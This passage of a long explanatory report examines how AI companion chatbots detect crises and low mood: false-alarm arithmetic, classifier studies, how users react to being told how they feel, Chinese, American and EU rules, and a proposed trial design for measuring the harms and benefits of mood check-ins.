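That is almost three times the true share. In its announcement, OpenAI does not give its detector's error rates or say whether it corrected for false alarms. The estimate could also be too low, because some people hide their plans or mention them only indirectly.

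A user's meaning may also become clear only over several conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes on earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT can use in a later chat. OpenAI says it keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns, not for general personalisation. In its internal tests, the summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy. That average doesn't show how often a summary contained a serious mistake, such as attributing a friend's suicidal thoughts to the user.

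### Why most alarms can be false

Two numbers describe a detector's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that it flags, and specificity is the share of other people that it correctly leaves alone. Neither number gives the chance that an alarm is right, which also depends on how common the problem is:

Share of alarms that are right = true alarms ÷ (true alarms + false alarms)

Suppose that 0.15% of users are in crisis and a detector has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. Then:

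(0.0015 × 0.90) ÷ (0.0015 × 0.90 + 0.9985 × 0.01) ≈ 0.12

Only about 12% of its alarms are right. Low mood is much more common but also harder to recognise. If 10% of users have a low mood and the detector has 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, the result is:

(0.10 × 0.80) ÷ (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20) ≈ 0.31

The table shows what this means for 100,000 users.

| | Crisis | Low mood |
|---|---|---|
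| People with the problem | 150 | 10,000 |
| True alarms | 135 | 8,000 |
| False alarms | 999 | 18,000 |
| Missed cases | 15 | 2,000 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 12% | 31% |

These alarms are still informative, because someone the crisis detector flags is about 80 times as likely to be in crisis as the average user. But a flag doesn't justify treating that person as if they were certainly in danger.

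Repeated checks produce more false alarms. If the low-mood detector checked a contented user every day and its errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a week would be 79%. In practice, its errors would probably be concentrated in certain users. Someone with a gloomy sense of humour might set it off most days, while someone who writes cheerfully might never do so.

A second check can reduce false alarms. Suppose 1,134 people out of 100,000 set off the crisis alarm. If a second, independent check is just as accurate as the first, about 122 true alarms and 10 false ones remain. More than 90% of the remaining alarms are then right, but the two checks together miss 28 or 29 of the 150 people in crisis, while one check alone misses 15. The gain may be smaller if both checks read the same ambiguous message, because they could make the same mistake.

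### Tests on real posts and conversations

The share of a filter's alarms that are correct depends on how common the problem is in the test sample. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) reports 96.7% sensitivity and 97.8% specificity for suicide, and 87.5% of the filter's alarms were correct. The published error counts imply that about 14% of the test items involved suicide. If only 0.15% had, about 6% of the alarms would have been correct at the same error rates.

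In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) tested the detection of suicidal thoughts and self-injury in conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot. Most of the researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing how the software had labelled them, and found suicidal thoughts or self-injury in six. An AI model that the researchers used as an auditor had flagged those six and five others, so 54.5% of its flags were correct.

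Its specificity was 99.2%. It did better than the detector in the crisis example mainly because the problem was more common, at 1% of conversations. If only 0.15% of conversations had involved suicidal thoughts or self-injury, about 15% of its alarms would have been correct. Six cases are also too few to establish its sensitivity, which could be anywhere from 54% to 100%.

The researchers ran the auditor on 20,000 conversations, and clinicians confirmed 80 cases that Ash's live classifier had missed. Both the classifier and the auditor flagged another 456 conversations. The classifier therefore caught at most 85% of the true cases among the conversations the auditor flagged, a figure that assumes all 456 were true cases. One user had set up a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm, and later messages in that code did not trigger the classifier.

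The chatbot nevertheless gave crisis resources in 77 of the 80 conversations. A chatbot can offer help in response to a message even when a separate classifier misses it.

Detectors also have to distinguish degrees of danger. For *Beyond the Flag*, Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026) collected 516 posts from a Reddit forum about suicide. A psychiatrist sorted them into four levels, from a mention of suicide without personal risk to a suicide attempt or immediate danger. The researchers then tested OpenAI's moderation tool, which other developers can use to screen messages.

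The researchers scored the tool with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of cases found with the share of alarms that are right. The tool scored 0.860 at separating the two more serious levels from the two less serious ones, but it averaged only 0.395 across all four levels and put too many posts in the most serious one. When the researchers gave a language model the psychiatrist's definitions of the levels, the average rose to 0.562.

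The psychiatrist who wrote those definitions also rated the posts, which may have favoured the second method. Two other psychiatrists rated 20 of the posts and never differed from the first by more than one level. But every post came from a forum about suicide, so the test cannot show how often the tool would raise an alarm about an ordinary complaint.

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes the opposite error in ChatGPT, reporting that when the system failed to block harmful content, a classifier had usually underestimated how serious the content was. Making a detector more sensitive can reduce such failures but usually produces more false alarms.

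### What each error costs the user

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the company does next. A novelist who asks about a character's suicide may find a helpline number irritating but can ignore it. If the company alerts the novelist's mother, it frightens her and exposes a private conversation. The novelist may then stop telling the chatbot anything personal, including things that would reveal a real crisis in the future.

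A missed crisis can leave someone without urgently needed help. Krishnan and colleagues argue that a company unable to distinguish degrees of risk must either treat every disclosure as an emergency, which wastes crisis resources, or respond mildly to all of them, which fails people in immediate danger.

Correct detection may also not be enough. NPR describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who told ChatGPT, but not her therapist, parents or best friend, about her suicidal thoughts. The chatbot recommended 988, the American crisis line, though it is unclear whether she contacted it. She died by suicide in February 2025. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that someone who intends to die needs to be connected to a person trained in assessing suicide risk.

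ChatGPT users can now choose a Trusted Contact for OpenAI to notify if it detects a serious safety concern. OpenAI says trained staff review every notification before it goes out and aim to do so in under an hour. The company admits that a notification may not always reflect exactly what the user is experiencing.

Human review is hard to provide for everyone. Among 900 million weekly users, the crisis detector in the example would raise about 10 million alarms a week. Spending two minutes on each would take roughly 8,500 reviewers working 40 hours a week. A company with fewer reviewers has to send them fewer cases, and may miss more people in crisis. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of reviewers who could not keep up with disturbing ChatGPT messages.

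Outside tests have also found problems with protections for teenagers. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report on alerts that did not reach parents. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media found failures in five key areas. An alert can fail because the classifier misses a message, a reviewer rejects the case or nobody sends the notification, so a safeguard's reliability depends on more than the classifier's accuracy.

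Missing a case of low mood usually does less harm than missing a risk of suicide. The user doesn't get a kind message but can still say that they feel bad. A false alarm about low mood may do more harm than a miss if the chatbot tells a contented person that they seem unhappy. It therefore makes sense to accept more false alarms about suicide than about low mood, as long as the first response is mild.

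### Body signals from phones and wearables

In their June 2026 synthesis, Astill Wright and colleagues report that passive tracking performed poorly in people with depression, with weak correlations. A correlation of 0.3 between step count and mood, for example, would leave 91% of the variation in mood unexplained.

The evidence in bipolar disorder is no more convincing. In *Performance of active and passive ambulatory assessment measures and mood monitoring*, Astill Wright, Bakstein and colleagues (2026) reviewed 42 studies with 7,813 participants. Some active measures agreed well with established clinical measures. They found little evidence on passive measures and concluded that it did not establish their validity for measuring mood. The studies also reported accuracy in 487 different ways, which were too varied to combine.

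Body signals are ambiguous without context. A high step count can come from a pleasant walk or from agitated pacing, and a racing heart can come from fear, coffee or climbing stairs. But passive tracking keeps working when people tire of answering questions. In a study by Dominiak and colleagues included in the review, patients' mood ratings were only 27.3% complete, while passive data were between 61.1% and 100% complete. People with depression also tend to prefer passive tracking because it takes less effort.

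Developers are already combining these signals with chatbots. *Doctors built an AI stress pal that picks body signals* (Mangalam, 2026) describes an AI assistant that uses data from smartwatches, phones and earbuds to detect changes in emotional state and offer more personal support. Conversation could supply some of the context missing from this data. For example, a user might mention a run that explains their raised heart rate. But the extra data may not help much. In the MEM-STRESS study, stress did not fall significantly more among people whose chatbot also used data from a smart ring than among those whose chatbot did not.

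### Inferring compared with asking

When people report their own mood, they can draw on things that software can't observe, such as whether they meant "I'm dead" as grief or laughter. Their answers can be inaccurate, because they may be embarrassed or tap "fine" out of habit, but they know what they answered and can change it. A mood inferred by software can shape its replies for weeks without the user getting a chance to correct it.

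Secrecy also makes misuse easier. A company could use an inferred low mood to choose which advertisements to show someone, or to send a notification when they are most likely to return to the app. It could do the same with an answer to a mood check-in, but users who have never mentioned their mood have less reason to suspect misuse.

Inferring a user's mood has a clear advantage over asking about it when the answer is already apparent. A user who is happily planning a holiday doesn't need to rate their mood, and neither does one who has just described a panic attack. The advantage is smaller when the chatbot tells the user its estimate, because "You seem low" suggests an answer in a way that an open question doesn't.

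### Being told "you seem low"

Several studies have tested whether people accept software's account of their feelings. In *On Being Told How We Feel* (2018), 64 people saw readings of their skin's electrical activity, which rises with sweating. The system labelled the readings as a sign of being "stressed" or "alert and engaged", or gave no interpretation. These labels significantly influenced how people judged their own emotions. Some set aside their own judgement because they believed the system had privileged information about them.

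In *Dice in the Black Box*, Springer, Hollis and Whittaker (2018) asked 12 people to write about three emotional events while a gauge appeared to measure how positive their writing was. The gauge actually moved at random, with a slight drift in one direction. Participants' median rating of its accuracy was 5 out of 7, or "slightly accurate".

Some participants made excuses for the gauge's mistakes. One wrote, "I did not give it enough to work with". Another thought their writing deserved a more neutral score but noted that their week had been hard, as if the gauge had detected a feeling they hadn't put into words. The pilot was small, and the researchers changed the system between the first four participants. It shows that people can believe a meaningless reading, but not that the reading changed their mood.

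Other people trust their own sense of their mood more than an automated reading. In *Emotionally Aware Moderation* (2025), participants who saw an analysis of the emotions in their own messages often thought it inaccurate. *The Data-Expectation Gap* (2025), a small study of smartwatch users, found that people trusted their own judgement when they were certain how they felt. Data suggesting they were worse off than they felt still sometimes worried them. Some people felt better after seeing data that was more positive than their mood, while a few felt it dismissed their distress.

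These results are compatible if people rely on software mainly when they are unsure of their feelings. Someone who has just got engaged will probably laugh at "you seem low", but someone who is tired and a little flat may accept it as an explanation. None of these studies tested a companion that users had confided in for months. Users might trust such a companion more than a gauge, or they might find it easier to disagree with because they can reply.

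Astill Wright and colleagues advise researchers who want to measure mood without changing it to limit the feedback an app gives users on their mood. They rate the evidence for this as moderate. The advice is for research tools, but it could matter for companions too, as the low-mood detector in the example shows. It would flag 260 of 1,000 users, 180 of whom did not have a low mood. If the companion told all 260 that they seemed low, and one in ten of the 180 came to feel low as a result, it would lower the mood of 18 people. Many of the other 80 would already have known they felt low.

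## Should a companion monitor wellbeing at all?

Monitoring can annoy users, upset a minority of them and produce wrong guesses about their mood. But a chatbot that ignores how people feel may miss someone in danger. Lawmakers, clinical researchers and legal scholars disagree about how much a company should try to find out.

### No monitoring

The best argument for collecting nothing is privacy. Xin Yanyan, who studies AI governance at Fudan University, warns in Legal Affairs Reference's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) that companions draw people into disclosing more and more, which companies can then use commercially. Users feel comforted while supplying emotional data for free. Several parties may handle that data, including the model's developer, the app's operator and the character's creator. If a company never records a user's low mood,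 nobody can leak that record or use it to time notifications.

In the same interview, Xin also accepts that companies have to pay some attention to users' condition, and says the right balance between autonomy and protection is still an open question. China, California and New York all require companies to respond to signs of suicide risk.

The main objection to a companion that doesn't monitor wellbeing at all is that it could fail a user in crisis. If a user writes that they have the pills in front of them, few people would defend a chatbot that changed the subject. A chatbot also can't reply sensibly to a sad message without taking the sadness into account. The most workable version of "no monitoring" is therefore a companion that responds to what users tell it but never scores or stores their mood, or asks about it unprompted.

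### Detecting crises only

American state laws come closest to this position. Xin's comparison of Chinese and American rules, *价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026), describes the American approach as letting people decide what kind of relationship they have with a chatbot. The law steps in only to prevent extreme outcomes such as suicide and self-harm.

The case for monitoring only for suicide risk is that suicide is serious enough to justify some intrusion and the obvious next step is to connect the person with help. Most users would never notice the monitoring, because it can ignore ordinary sadness. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the technology commission of Virginia's legislature, recommends crisis protocols for all users, not just minors. It also recommends them for general chatbots, because people turn to those for companionship too.

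The main objection is that some harm builds up without a crisis. China Daily's *Boundaries set for AI companionship* (2026) describes Zhao Jie, a 27-year-old office worker in Beijing who confided in a chatbot when she was angry or upset. She came to depend on it, kept her phone in her hand all the time and felt anxious when she couldn't reach the chatbot. A suicide detector would have had nothing to flag. But Zhao realised on her own that she needed help and went back to counselling, so her case doesn't show that software should have intervened.

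A company that looks only for crises also has to decide what to do about false alarms, which can outnumber the true ones.

### Tracking that users choose and control

The clinical researchers in Nottingham who reviewed mood tracking support this position, recommending that patients choose what they record and how often. JCOTS similarly suggests that chatbot companies let all users adjust the features linked to emotional harm, and keep those features off until a user turns them on. Its examples include follow-on questions, so a chatbot could ask "Tell me more about how you're feeling now?" only if the user had turned such questions on.

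Letting users choose whether a companion tracks their mood fits the evidence that tracking affects people differently. Someone with bipolar disorder may want daily questions to catch the next episode early, while someone who installed a companion for company may find the same questions tiresome. Asking permission also makes the collection of mood data less secretive.

However, people are bad at predicting how measurement will affect them, as Etkin's experiments with step counts showed. A companion can also make the choice to be tracked less free than it looks. After six months of affectionate conversation, it is harder to say no to "Can I check in on you each evening?" than to leave a switch off in a settings menu. And someone who is getting worse may never turn tracking on.

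### Continuous monitoring with intervention

董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, make the most detailed case for continuous monitoring. The two legal scholars, Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin of Xiamen University, argue that China's rules protect people by age and overlook adults who are mentally vulnerable. They borrow their solution from finance, where firms check whether a risky investment suits a client before selling it. Their system would work like this:

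1. Before someone opens a high-risk feature, such as a customised romantic partner, the company assesses them with age checks, a standard questionnaire and signs from their behaviour.
2. The company matches features to the result. A high-risk user with nobody to look after them could lose access to the most immersive features, while a user at moderate risk might get time limits or stronger warnings.
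3. The company repeats the assessment when the user's behaviour changes markedly or an alarm goes off.
4. Users can challenge the result, submit a medical report and have a person review the decision.

The argument for repeating the assessment is that people's mental states change. A user who was fine in January may be in trouble by June and may not realise how much they have come to rely on the chatbot. In Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026), Zhang Jiyu, a technology law specialist at Renmin University, supports a graduated response in which the chatbot would offer support when the risk is general and alert a chosen contact when it is serious.

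The main objection is that such a system would collect intimate information about everyone to protect a minority, and would often be wrong. Dong and Wang acknowledge that mental state is usually sensitive personal information. They want companies to collect as little as necessary and not to use the results for advertising profiles or pricing. But when a doctor's assessment differs from the software's, they would follow the more cautious one. A user could therefore lose a feature because of the software's assessment even if her psychiatrist considers her well. The questionnaires would also make people examine their mood more often, which is the starting point of the argument that mood tracking is harmful.

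### China's draft and final rules

China came close to requiring continuous monitoring. In December 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules for AI services that imitate people and interact emotionally with users. Under the draft (国家互联网信息办公室, 2025), companies would have to assess users' emotions and their dependence on the product, while protecting their privacy, and intervene when they found extreme emotions or addiction.

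Five government bodies issued the final measures on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. The table compares the draft with the full text as translated by the Japanese law firm シティユーワ法律事務所 in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

| Subject | Draft | Final measures |
|---|---|---|
| General duty | Assess users' emotions and dependence | Promptly identify safety risks that users face |
| Extreme emotions | Take necessary measures to intervene | Produce calming content and encourage the user to seek help |
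| Suicide or self-harm | A person takes over the chat, and the company contacts a guardian or emergency contact | The company provides help and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
| Whose emergency contact to collect | Minors and older people | All users |
| Signs of dependence | Pop-up saying that the content comes from AI | The same |
| Long sessions | After two hours, a reminder to pause | Every two hours, a reminder to watch the time |
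| Using chats to train AI | Separate consent for all chat data | Separate consent for sensitive personal information in chats |

The final text dropped the general duty to assess emotions. It does not require a companion to ask about everyday mood or record it. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026), written by lawyers at the firm Han Kun, interprets the final rule as a minimum responsibility to identify and respond to risk in particular situations.

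Some monitoring is still unavoidable. The measures require a company to be able to warn users who show signs of dependence, which it can't do without looking for those signs. It must also carry out a safety assessment when it launches a companion or reaches 100,000 monthly users. The assessment has to cover how the company identifies users in extreme situations, so a company that avoided looking for them would have trouble passing.

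The requirement for a person to take over the conversation also disappeared. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*, had reported legal scholar Jeremy Daum's objection that a stranger suddenly joining a conversation the user thought was private could make things worse. It is unclear from the published rules whether this objection led to the change.

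The final measures go further than the draft in other ways. Companies must now contact someone when a user faces or has suffered a major financial loss, even if the user shows no sign of self-harm. If a man tells his companion that he has lost his savings to fraud, the company could tell his wife.

The two-hour reminder applies to everyone who uses a companion continuously. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes it as being for users who show signs of dependence, but the full text of the rules has no such condition. Fines run from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for serious violations or for refusing to correct a problem, and up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) if the violation endangers someone's life or health and causes harm. An order to suspend the service would matter much more to a large company than these fines.

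A technical standard may eventually settle which chatbots these rules cover. Singer and Sheehan describe a proposal by Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who helps draft Chinese standards. A conversation would count as emotional interaction if it met two of three conditions: the software recognises emotions, the emotions it recognises affect its replies, and it speaks in a consistently empathetic style. A warm companion that did not try to recognise emotions would meet only the last condition, so the rules would not cover it. This would give companies a reason to monitor less, but their users would lose the rules' protection in a crisis.

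### California, New York and the European Union

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, does not require companies to track mood. According to ETO AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025), operators can't offer a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. People can sue for damages.

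In September 2026, California added laws to protect children online, including limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*).

New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal thoughts or self-harm. JCOTS notes that terms like this are vague and that no technical agency exists to clarify them. If a company dropped its check-ins, its product might fall outside the law's definition of a companion, and the company would then have no duty under the law to detect suicidal users.

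By the end of July 2026, 16 American states had passed chatbot laws, and several other proposals had copied California's law. Congress had passed none, although the House had approved a bill that would require chatbots to give minors crisis resources and, after three hours, a reminder to take a break.

The European Union's AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems, which it defines as systems that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. This definition doesn't cover a companion that infers sadness only from the words someone types, and the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on banned practices support this reading. However, the way a person types can count as biometric data. An app like Earkick, which advertises mood detection from voice, video and typing patterns, could therefore fall under the definition.

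Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban does not affect people using a companion at home. Other emotion recognition systems count as high-risk, which brings duties such as testing and documentation. Those duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them, so they may not apply yet. Han Kun's lawyers reported in April 2026 that some members of the European Parliament wanted to classify AI companions as high-risk, which would cover text-only companions too.

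Data protection law applies whether or not the AI Act does. Italy's data protection authority has fined Replika's maker €5 million, which shows that European regulators can act against a companion without a special rule on emotions.

### Detecting danger while collecting less

A company's duty to detect danger can conflict with its duty to collect little data, and how much depends on what it has to detect. The table lists the least information each task seems to need. These minimums are inferred from the tasks and are not a legal standard.

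| Task | Information needed | How long the company must keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Respond to a suicidal message | The current conversation | Until the conversation ends |
| Remind someone after two hours | The time the session started | Until the session ends |
| Contact someone in an emergency | A name and a phone number | As long as the account exists |
| Notice growing dependence | Patterns of use over time | Weeks or months |
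| Assess everyone's emotions | A mood estimate for every user | Weeks or months, to see changes |

Crisis detection needs little storage. Software can check a message as it arrives, show a helpline number and discard its estimate of the risk. Limiting storage becomes a serious problem when the danger is only visible across several conversations. JCOTS suggests that minors' accounts should by default keep no data between chats. A chatbot with that setting could not connect a teenager's remark on Monday about giving away her guitar with a remark on Thursday that nobody would miss her.

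China's measures contain the same tension. They give users the right to copy and delete their chat history and bar companies from sharing it with third parties without consent unless another law allows it. But they also require companies to ask every user for a guardian or emergency contact, including the great majority who will never need one. The contact's details are personal data too, and that person may not know the company has them.

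Protecting minors can also require collecting more data about everyone. A company that must treat teenagers differently has to find out which users are teenagers, and JCOTS warns that age checks may lead companies to collect more information about minors. If a user tells a companion about a breakup and also uploads an identity document, anyone who gains access to both can connect the breakup to that person.

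California requires operators to report each year how many crisis referrals they made, but to leave out users' personal information, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. Regulators can learn something from these reports without seeing personal data, but a count doesn't show how many referrals went to people in danger. A company that made 50,000 referrals might have helped many such people, or it might have a detector that mistakes song lyrics for suicidal thoughts.

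JCOTS also proposes that lawmakers consider exempting chatbots whose design rules out long sessions or memory between conversations. The exemption would give companies a reason to store less data, though users who value being remembered would probably choose other products.

### Design choices

Most recommendations for companions go beyond the evidence. JCOTS itself says little research shows which design features cause emotional harm across the population. In the table below, "tested" means an experiment compared the choice with an alternative in a chatbot or a mood questionnaire. "Inferred" means research in another setting supports it, and "untested" means it rests on reasoning alone.

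| Feature | Choice | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Ask three times a day instead of nine | Tested | Made no difference to students' mood over a week |
| Wording | Ask what happened and what would help, not why the user feels bad | Inferred | Research on abstract and concrete thinking |
| Display | Show words and activities, not a percentage or a streak of good days | Inferred | Experiments on counting and on valuing happiness |
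| Memory | Bring up plans rather than past feelings, and delete mood notes after a set time | Untested | Might avoid reviving old distress |
| Opt-out | Keep check-ins off until the user turns them on, and make them easy to stop | Inferred | Patients want choice, but no trial shows that it prevents harm |
| Goodbyes | End the conversation without another question | Tested | People left sooner than after manipulative replies, but nobody measured wellbeing |
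| Breaks | Remind users after two hours | Untested | Required in China |
| Referral | Offer a crisis line or a person the user has chosen | Untested | No known trial has measured the effect on companion users |

The students' result may not hold for a lonely user whose companion asks nine personal questions a day for a year. A cautious company would start with few check-ins or none, let users ask for more, and stop asking if someone ignores several in a row.

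A companion should still respond to a crisis when the user has turned off check-ins. Many people who don't want a chatbot to ask about their day would still want it to respond if they said they were going to kill themselves. The company could explain this when the user first opens the app: "I won't ask about your mood unless you want me to. If you tell me your life is in danger, I'll suggest people who can help." Users would then know what the software looks for before they confide in it.

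Both companies and lawmakers favor break reminders. Character.AI announced a notification after an hour's use in December 2024, and OpenAI added reminders for long ChatGPT sessions in August 2025. But a timer for continuous use can miss heavy users. China Daily cites an estimate that people used AI social apps an average of 167.9 times a month in spring 2025, or between five and six times a day. Someone who opened a companion five times a day for 90 minutes each time would use it for seven and a half hours without seeing China's two-hour reminder.

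A daily total would show this, but it could also give users another number to feel bad about. JCOTS suggests showing users a summary of their usage at the end of every session. The summary might prompt some users to call a friend but make others ashamed of spending the evening with a chatbot.

When a companion refers users to other people, it should also do more than list phone numbers, because some users already have someone to turn to. In an American Psychological Association survey cited by JCOTS, 35% of psychologists said they had patients who used a chatbot as an additional mental health professional. For those patients, asking "Would you like to tell your therapist about this?" may be better than suggesting a helpline they have never called.

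An emergency contact can help when a user is in immediate danger, but the contact may also be contributing to the user's distress. For example, a teenager may be suicidal because of how her stepfather treats her, and he may be the contact on her account. OpenAI's Trusted Contact lets users choose the person, while China's measures require companies to collect a contact from everyone. In either case, users should be able to change the contact easily and should know in advance what would lead the company to call.

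## How benefit and harm could be measured

Measuring whether check-ins help or harm users requires a trial in which only the check-ins differ between groups, with measures that can detect both effects. Astill Wright and colleagues call for similar trials of tracking on its own in people with mood disorders. A company can count how many users answer its check-ins, but that doesn't show whether the check-ins benefit them.

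### What to measure

| Outcome | Possible measure | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | WHO-5, five statements about the past two weeks, and a question on life satisfaction | Whether people are better or worse off overall |
| Depressive symptoms | PHQ-9, nine symptoms over the past two weeks | Whether anyone is becoming ill |
| Rumination | The five brooding statements | Whether check-ins make people dwell on distress |
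| Concern about happiness | Statements about worrying over and judging one's happiness | Whether check-ins or graphs lead to self-judgement |
| Time with people | Hours spent with others in person | Whether the chatbot is replacing human company |
| Dependence | Questions about distress without the chatbot and use that is hard to control | Whether people feel unable to stop |

The WHO-5, a World Health Organization questionnaire, is a good main outcome because it can detect improvement in people who are already well. It runs from 0 to 100, and higher scores are better. The PHQ-9 runs from 0 to 27, and higher scores mean more symptoms, so someone who starts at 1 has almost no room to improve.

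Dependence scales have a similar problem. In the four-week ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues, emotional dependence averaged 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week, so the scale could measure an increase but had little room to measure a decrease.

### Why engagement, satisfaction and mood after a chat mislead

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) measured both immediate reactions and later wellbeing. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions of an AI model, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship, and to conversations about either emotional topics or politics. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

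People's mood right after a conversation was about 2.5 points out of 100 higher with the warmer versions than with the colder ones. But after four weeks, people who had used the warmer versions scored no better on a measure of emotional health that combined the WHO-5 with questions on depression and anxiety (a difference of 0.00 standard deviations, 95% interval −0.05 to 0.05).

Satisfaction also depended on when the researchers asked. People rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. A company that chose its chatbot's style using first-day ratings would overestimate how much people would like it a month later.

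Engagement is a poor measure of benefit too. Zhang and colleagues point out that time spent with a companion can indicate commercial success even when users are losing human contact. Usage data also don't show whether a user left because they had recovered or because the check-ins upset them.

Heavy use doesn't prove harm. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted with a companion every day or played word games. The word games were more habit-forming. The groups did not differ overall in loneliness or social health, though a trial of that size could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more.

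Kirk and colleagues' comparison of topics is more relevant to mood tracking. People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than those who discussed politics (−0.11 to −0.01). The difference is very small and may not mean that talking about feelings did harm. In a separate study, people who had talked to the AI only once had about the same emotional health a month later as the emotional-topics group, so the politics group may have gained something the emotional-topics group did not. However, the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two studies.

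### When the check-in is also the measuring tool

Researchers can learn how users feel from their answers to check-ins, but they can't use those answers to compare users who get check-ins with users who don't, because the second group has none. Sending that group a daily mood question would give them much of the treatment they were supposed to go without.

*Reducing bias in trials due to reactions to measurement* (French, Miles and colleagues, 2021) calls this contamination, which makes the groups more alike and so hides a real effect. Measuring only the users who get check-ins would cause a different bias, because any reaction to the extra questions would look like an effect of the chatbot. French and colleagues recommend measuring every group in the same way and avoiding measures that resemble the treatment.

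A study of check-ins should measure wellbeing with a few questions, asked rarely and outside the chat. For example, a university could email every participant the same questionnaire at the start and after three and six months. The companion should not ask the questions, partly because people may hide bad news from a chatbot they are fond of, or ignore its messages when they feel worst.

Infrequent questionnaires are a practical way to measure rumination because they may allow smaller trials. In the app trials that Webb and colleagues analysed, the difference between groups was 0.37 standard deviations on questionnaires and 0.14 on ratings that people gave several times a day. A trial would need about 115 people per group to detect the larger difference and 800 to detect the smaller. However, the questionnaires may partly record a change in how people see themselves rather than in how much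 they ruminate.

Even a questionnaire given only rarely could affect people. French and colleagues describe a way to test for this, the Solomon four-group design, in which researchers also randomly decide who completes the starting questionnaire. If daily check-ins had the same effect whether or not people completed it, the questionnaire probably didn't distort the result.

### A trial of check-ins and mood graphs

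The trial would recruit new users of one companion chatbot, since existing users who disliked its check-ins may already have left. It would randomly assign them to no, weekly or daily check-ins. Half of each group would also see a graph of their mood, making six groups.

Daily check-ins bring people back to the app, which could affect them whatever the message is about. To separate this effect from that of being asked about mood, the companion could send every participant one unprompted message a day and vary only how many are about mood. Users without check-ins would get only messages on other topics, such as "Did you finish that book?" Users with weekly check-ins would get one question about mood and six messages on other topics each week.

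Users without check-ins have no answers to plot on the graph, so software could infer mood from everyone's ordinary conversations and show the result only to those assigned a graph. The graph would sometimes be wrong, but its data would come from the same source in all six groups. Participants would need to agree to this use of their conversations before joining.

Everything else would stay the same, including how the companion responds when a user brings up a bad day and what help it offers in a crisis. The trial therefore could not show what happens when a chatbot ignores signs of suicide risk, which would be unethical to test.

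Six months is the shortest useful follow-up, because a month is too short for friendships to fade or for many users to tire of the questions. A final questionnaire after a year would show whether any effect lasted.

The number of people needed depends on the smallest effect worth finding. With 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect that exists, and a 5% threshold for significance, the formula is:

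People per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ SMD² ≈ 15.7 ÷ SMD²

Detecting a standardized mean difference (SMD) of 0.2 requires about 390 people per group, and detecting half that effect requires about four times as many, or 1,570. On a wellbeing scale with a standard deviation of 20 points, an SMD of 0.1 is a difference of 2 points. One person would hardly notice a difference that small, but it could matter across millions of users.

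Because the trial tests check-ins and graphs together, it can use every participant in both comparisons.

| | No graph | Graph | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check-ins | 785 | 785 | 1,570 |
| Weekly check-ins | 785 | 785 | 1,570 |
| Daily check-ins | 785 | 785 | 1,570 |
| Total | 2,355 | 2,355 | 4,710 |

With these numbers, the trial could detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between daily check-ins and none, and of about 0.08 between having a graph and not having one. It could detect whether the graph changes the effect of daily check-ins only if the effects with and without a graph differed by at least 0.2 standard deviations. Detecting a difference of 0.1 between those effects would take about 3,140 people in each of the six groups.

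A trial that needs about 4,700 people to finish must recruit more than that, because some will drop out. If 28% dropped out, as in the tracking studies that Astill Wright and colleagues reviewed, it would need to recruit about 6,540 people. If only 37% finished, as in Zhang and colleagues' follow-up of Character.AI users, it would need about 12,700. Kirk and colleagues kept 89% of their participants, but only for four weeks.

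Adjusting for starting scores can reduce the number of participants needed because those scores explain much of the variation in final scores. If scores at the start and at six months correlated at 0.6, the adjustment would cut the number needed by 36%, from 1,570 to about 1,000 per group. This is a reason to give most participants the starting questionnaire despite the small risk that it affects them.

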